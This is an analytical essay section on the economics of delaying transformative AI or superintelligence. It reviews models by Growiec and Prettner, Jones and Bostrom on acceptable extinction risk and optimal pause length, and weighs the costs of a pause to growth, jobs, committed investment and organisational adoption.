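Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society should probably avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. They define it as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, which is a higher bar than a second Industrial Revolution. In their main case, the economy grows 1.75 percent a year without this AI and 30 percent with it, risk aversion (γ) is 1.5, and wellbeing next year counts for 3 percent less than wellbeing now. Adopting the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If γ is 1 instead, the limit rises to 45 percent.

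They also find that certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years later. This is the same result, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 accounts for only 0.28 percent of the future's value. Anyone who cares about distant descendants as much as about people today would reject that trade.

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent is lower than Jones's figures largely because they place a higher value on life today. They set wellbeing at zero at subsistence consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Using Jones's value in their model raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. But Jones's value is based on estimates from choices about small risks to individuals, and people may reasonably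 want to be more careful about risks to everyone's survival.

Another of their results depends less on this choice. Even with γ at 1, which favours growth far more than their main case does, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. The same people would wait roughly six to eight years for the faster growth if that removed the whole 10 percent risk.

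### A worked example of one year's delay

At Jones's growth rates, an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, a little less than the world does now, would produce $110 trillion the next year with transformative AI and $102 trillion without it. If the AI arrives a year late and growth then rises to 10 percent, the economy remains about 7 percent smaller than it would have been, and the lost output adds up to almost $130 trillion over ten years. At Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, the delayed economy is $28 trillion smaller after the first year and remains 22 percent smaller.

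These sums exaggerate the harm, because most of the loss falls on people who will be much richer than anyone today. Jones's second model allows for this. With γ at 2, if safe AI would raise growth to 10 percent, delaying it by a year does as much harm as an immediate 0.19 percent chance of extinction. If it would raise growth to 30 percent, the figure is only 0.25 percent. But if it would raise growth to 10 percent and also halve the death rate, the figure is 0.64 percent.

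A year's delay is worthwhile in all three cases if it lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimated, but in none of them if a year of safety work removes only a tenth of a point.

### Future generations or people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives, but the galaxies will last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of extinction. Someone who gives all possible future people equal weight should therefore accept a very long delay for a small increase in safety.

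Longer lives can change how someone who gives more weight to the future views a choice between building AI now and never building it. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and AI that makes consumption infinite, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument for patience, because never building AI would deny longer lives to all future generations, while a ten-year delay would deny them only to people who died during those ten years.

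Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, and for them delay is much more expensive. They have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

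where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. The calculation treats a small chance of living for millennia as equal to a high chance of living for decades, and few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. It also compares launching now with never launching, and those are rarely the only options.

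### The best time to launch

Bostrom's next model allows waiting. Let m be the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, m₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch, and k the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of launching. Waiting lowers that risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

p = (m − m₁) / (m + k).

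If life expectancy is 40 years before launch and 1,400 after, m is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and p, the risk level at which society should launch, is about 19 percent. Risk falls to that level in eight months if it starts at 20 percent and in 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

Other versions of the model discount future years by 3 percent, or also assume that life after superintelligence is twice as good and that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many. The best delays are:

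| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Basic model | With discounting | With discounting, better lives and less value for each extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
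| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years |

Fast safety research shortens the best delay because the needed safety work is done sooner. Very slow research can shorten it too, because people would die waiting for small improvements in safety. Discounting future benefits makes waiting more attractive because most of the gain from superintelligence would come centuries from now.

The assumed death rate is too high, which overstates the harm of waiting. By Bostrom's own count, 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That is about 0.76 percent of the world's population, but setting m at 1/40 means that 2.5 percent die each year, regardless of age. With 0.76 percent in the formula, society should wait until the risk falls to 6 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because the people alive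 today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years. A starting risk of 5 percent would still justify launching at once.

Bostrom also considers a pause between when developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) and when they do. He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system. In one case, it removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is then about four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 16 months if it is 20 or 50 percent, and a little over six years if it is 80 percent.

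In many cases it would also be best to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. If the initial risk is 20 percent, it would be best to have AGI immediately and pause for 16 months before deploying it. Deployment would then come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends heavily on a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and on developers stopping when they have a system worth trillions of dollars.

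Fewer people would die during a pause if doctors could keep people alive longer without superintelligence. If death rates dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year at the start of the pause, the best pause length for a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 16 months to more than six years. Developing treatments for ageing with existing AI models would therefore make a long pause easier to justify.

### Objections to counting only the living

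Critics commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object mainly to its moral starting point. They argue that people alive now also care about their children's future and whether humanity survives, which a count of their own years of life leaves out. One critic adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

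Bostrom replies that he does not hold this view, all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex morality. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true of their budgets, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction.

People alive now also have conflicting interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Jones finds that interests also differ by income, because poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept risk. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would justify an earlier launch. But poor people benefit only if they can get the new treatments and a share of the new wealth, which the model assumes.

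The people who decide may be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or company executives with little fear of extinction will choose for everyone.

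### Growth and jobs during a slowdown

The economy would still grow rapidly during Plan A's ten-year delay. Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting companies trade their allowances. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a "citizens' dividend" from the proceeds.

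If these projections are right, postponing superintelligence costs little in income. An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, and by then extra wealth adds little to most people's wellbeing. The AI systems would match top human experts, so they could work on medicine too. People would still miss out on whatever superintelligence could do that millions of fast, expert-level systems could not.

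Growth this fast is hard to believe, though. To double output in a year, a country has to add as much productive capacity as it built up in its whole history, and no large country has sustained growth of even 20 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner doubt that an economic explosion is possible while people still make the important decisions, because human decision-making is too slow. Plan A keeps people in charge throughout, so if Growiec and Prettner are right, growth under the plan would be much slower and far more would be lost through its ten-year delay.

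The scenario also gives workers little time to adjust. If the share of Americans with jobs fell from about half today to 8 percent within ten years, roughly 14 million jobs would be lost each year. The recession that began in 2007 destroyed fewer than 9 million in about two years. Plan A relies on replacing wages because most people who lost their jobs would not find new ones.

A slower spread of AI would help workers more if they still had other work to move to. In an occupation whose workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, retirement alone would halve the workforce in 20 years if employers stopped hiring. If AI halved it in five years, only 12.5 percent of the workers would have retired, and another 37.5 percent would have to leave early. Stretching the change to seven years would reduce the share leaving early to 32.5 percent.

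A pause that delays the change without making it more gradual gives people notice but no extra time to adjust once it begins. Students could choose other careers, but a 50-year-old accountant would gain little beyond two more years of salary. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises American productivity by about 3.5 percent over a decade. That is slow enough for labour markets to adjust without a sustained rise in unemployment, so workers would not need a pause to give them time.

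### Money already committed

Companies have promised to spend large sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. If a pause left a leased building half empty, the company would still have to pay the lease.

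The waste depends on how much equipment stands idle. For example, $1 trillion of chips and servers that last five years lose $200 billion in value each year. If a pause left a quarter of them unused for a year, it would waste $50 billion. The AI Futures Project's pause would avoid much of this by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Prices would probably fall, so customers would gain part of what investors lost. Gan's learn-then-replay policy would also keep the chips busy, but customers would be worse off.

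Individual companies could still fail. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. The commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly to pay for them. If a pause bankrupted it, another company could rent its data centres cheaply. Investors would lose much more than the economy would, unless their losses spread to banks and caused a recession.

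Adding falls in share prices to the lost output in the worked example would count some losses twice. Shares fall because investors expect lower profits, and those lost profits are already part of the lost output. The falls also give investors and companies strong reasons to oppose a pause.

### If organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital or a tax office has to reorganise its work before a better model makes much difference, and that can take years.

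People with very different expectations of AI think existing systems could still bring benefits if progress slowed or stopped. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* finds that even if progress slowed significantly, people could still gain from new ways of building existing systems into products and daily work. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still, over about 20 years, transform the world as much as the internet did.

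The harm from a pause depends on why organisations are slow to adopt AI. If they can absorb only a limited amount of change at a time, a backlog builds up. Suppose they need three years to absorb each year of AI progress. After six years they have absorbed two years' worth and have another four years' worth waiting, which will take them 12 years to absorb. A two-year pause at that point would do them almost no harm in the short run, and none at all if AI capability caught up with where it would have been without the pause before the backlog ran out.

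If each new technology instead takes a fixed time to reach people, the loss from a pause still occurs, but later. A drug that needs ten years of trials arrives a year late if scientists discover it a year late. At a 3 percent discount rate, a loss of income ten years away counts for about a quarter less than the same loss now, but just as many patients miss the drug. The argument about organisations therefore reduces the estimated loss from a pause more for office work than for medicine, where trials cause much of the delay.

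A pause in AI development would almost immediately slow work whose results computers can check. A mathematician can use a computer-checked proof the day it appears, and a programmer can run new code at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones.
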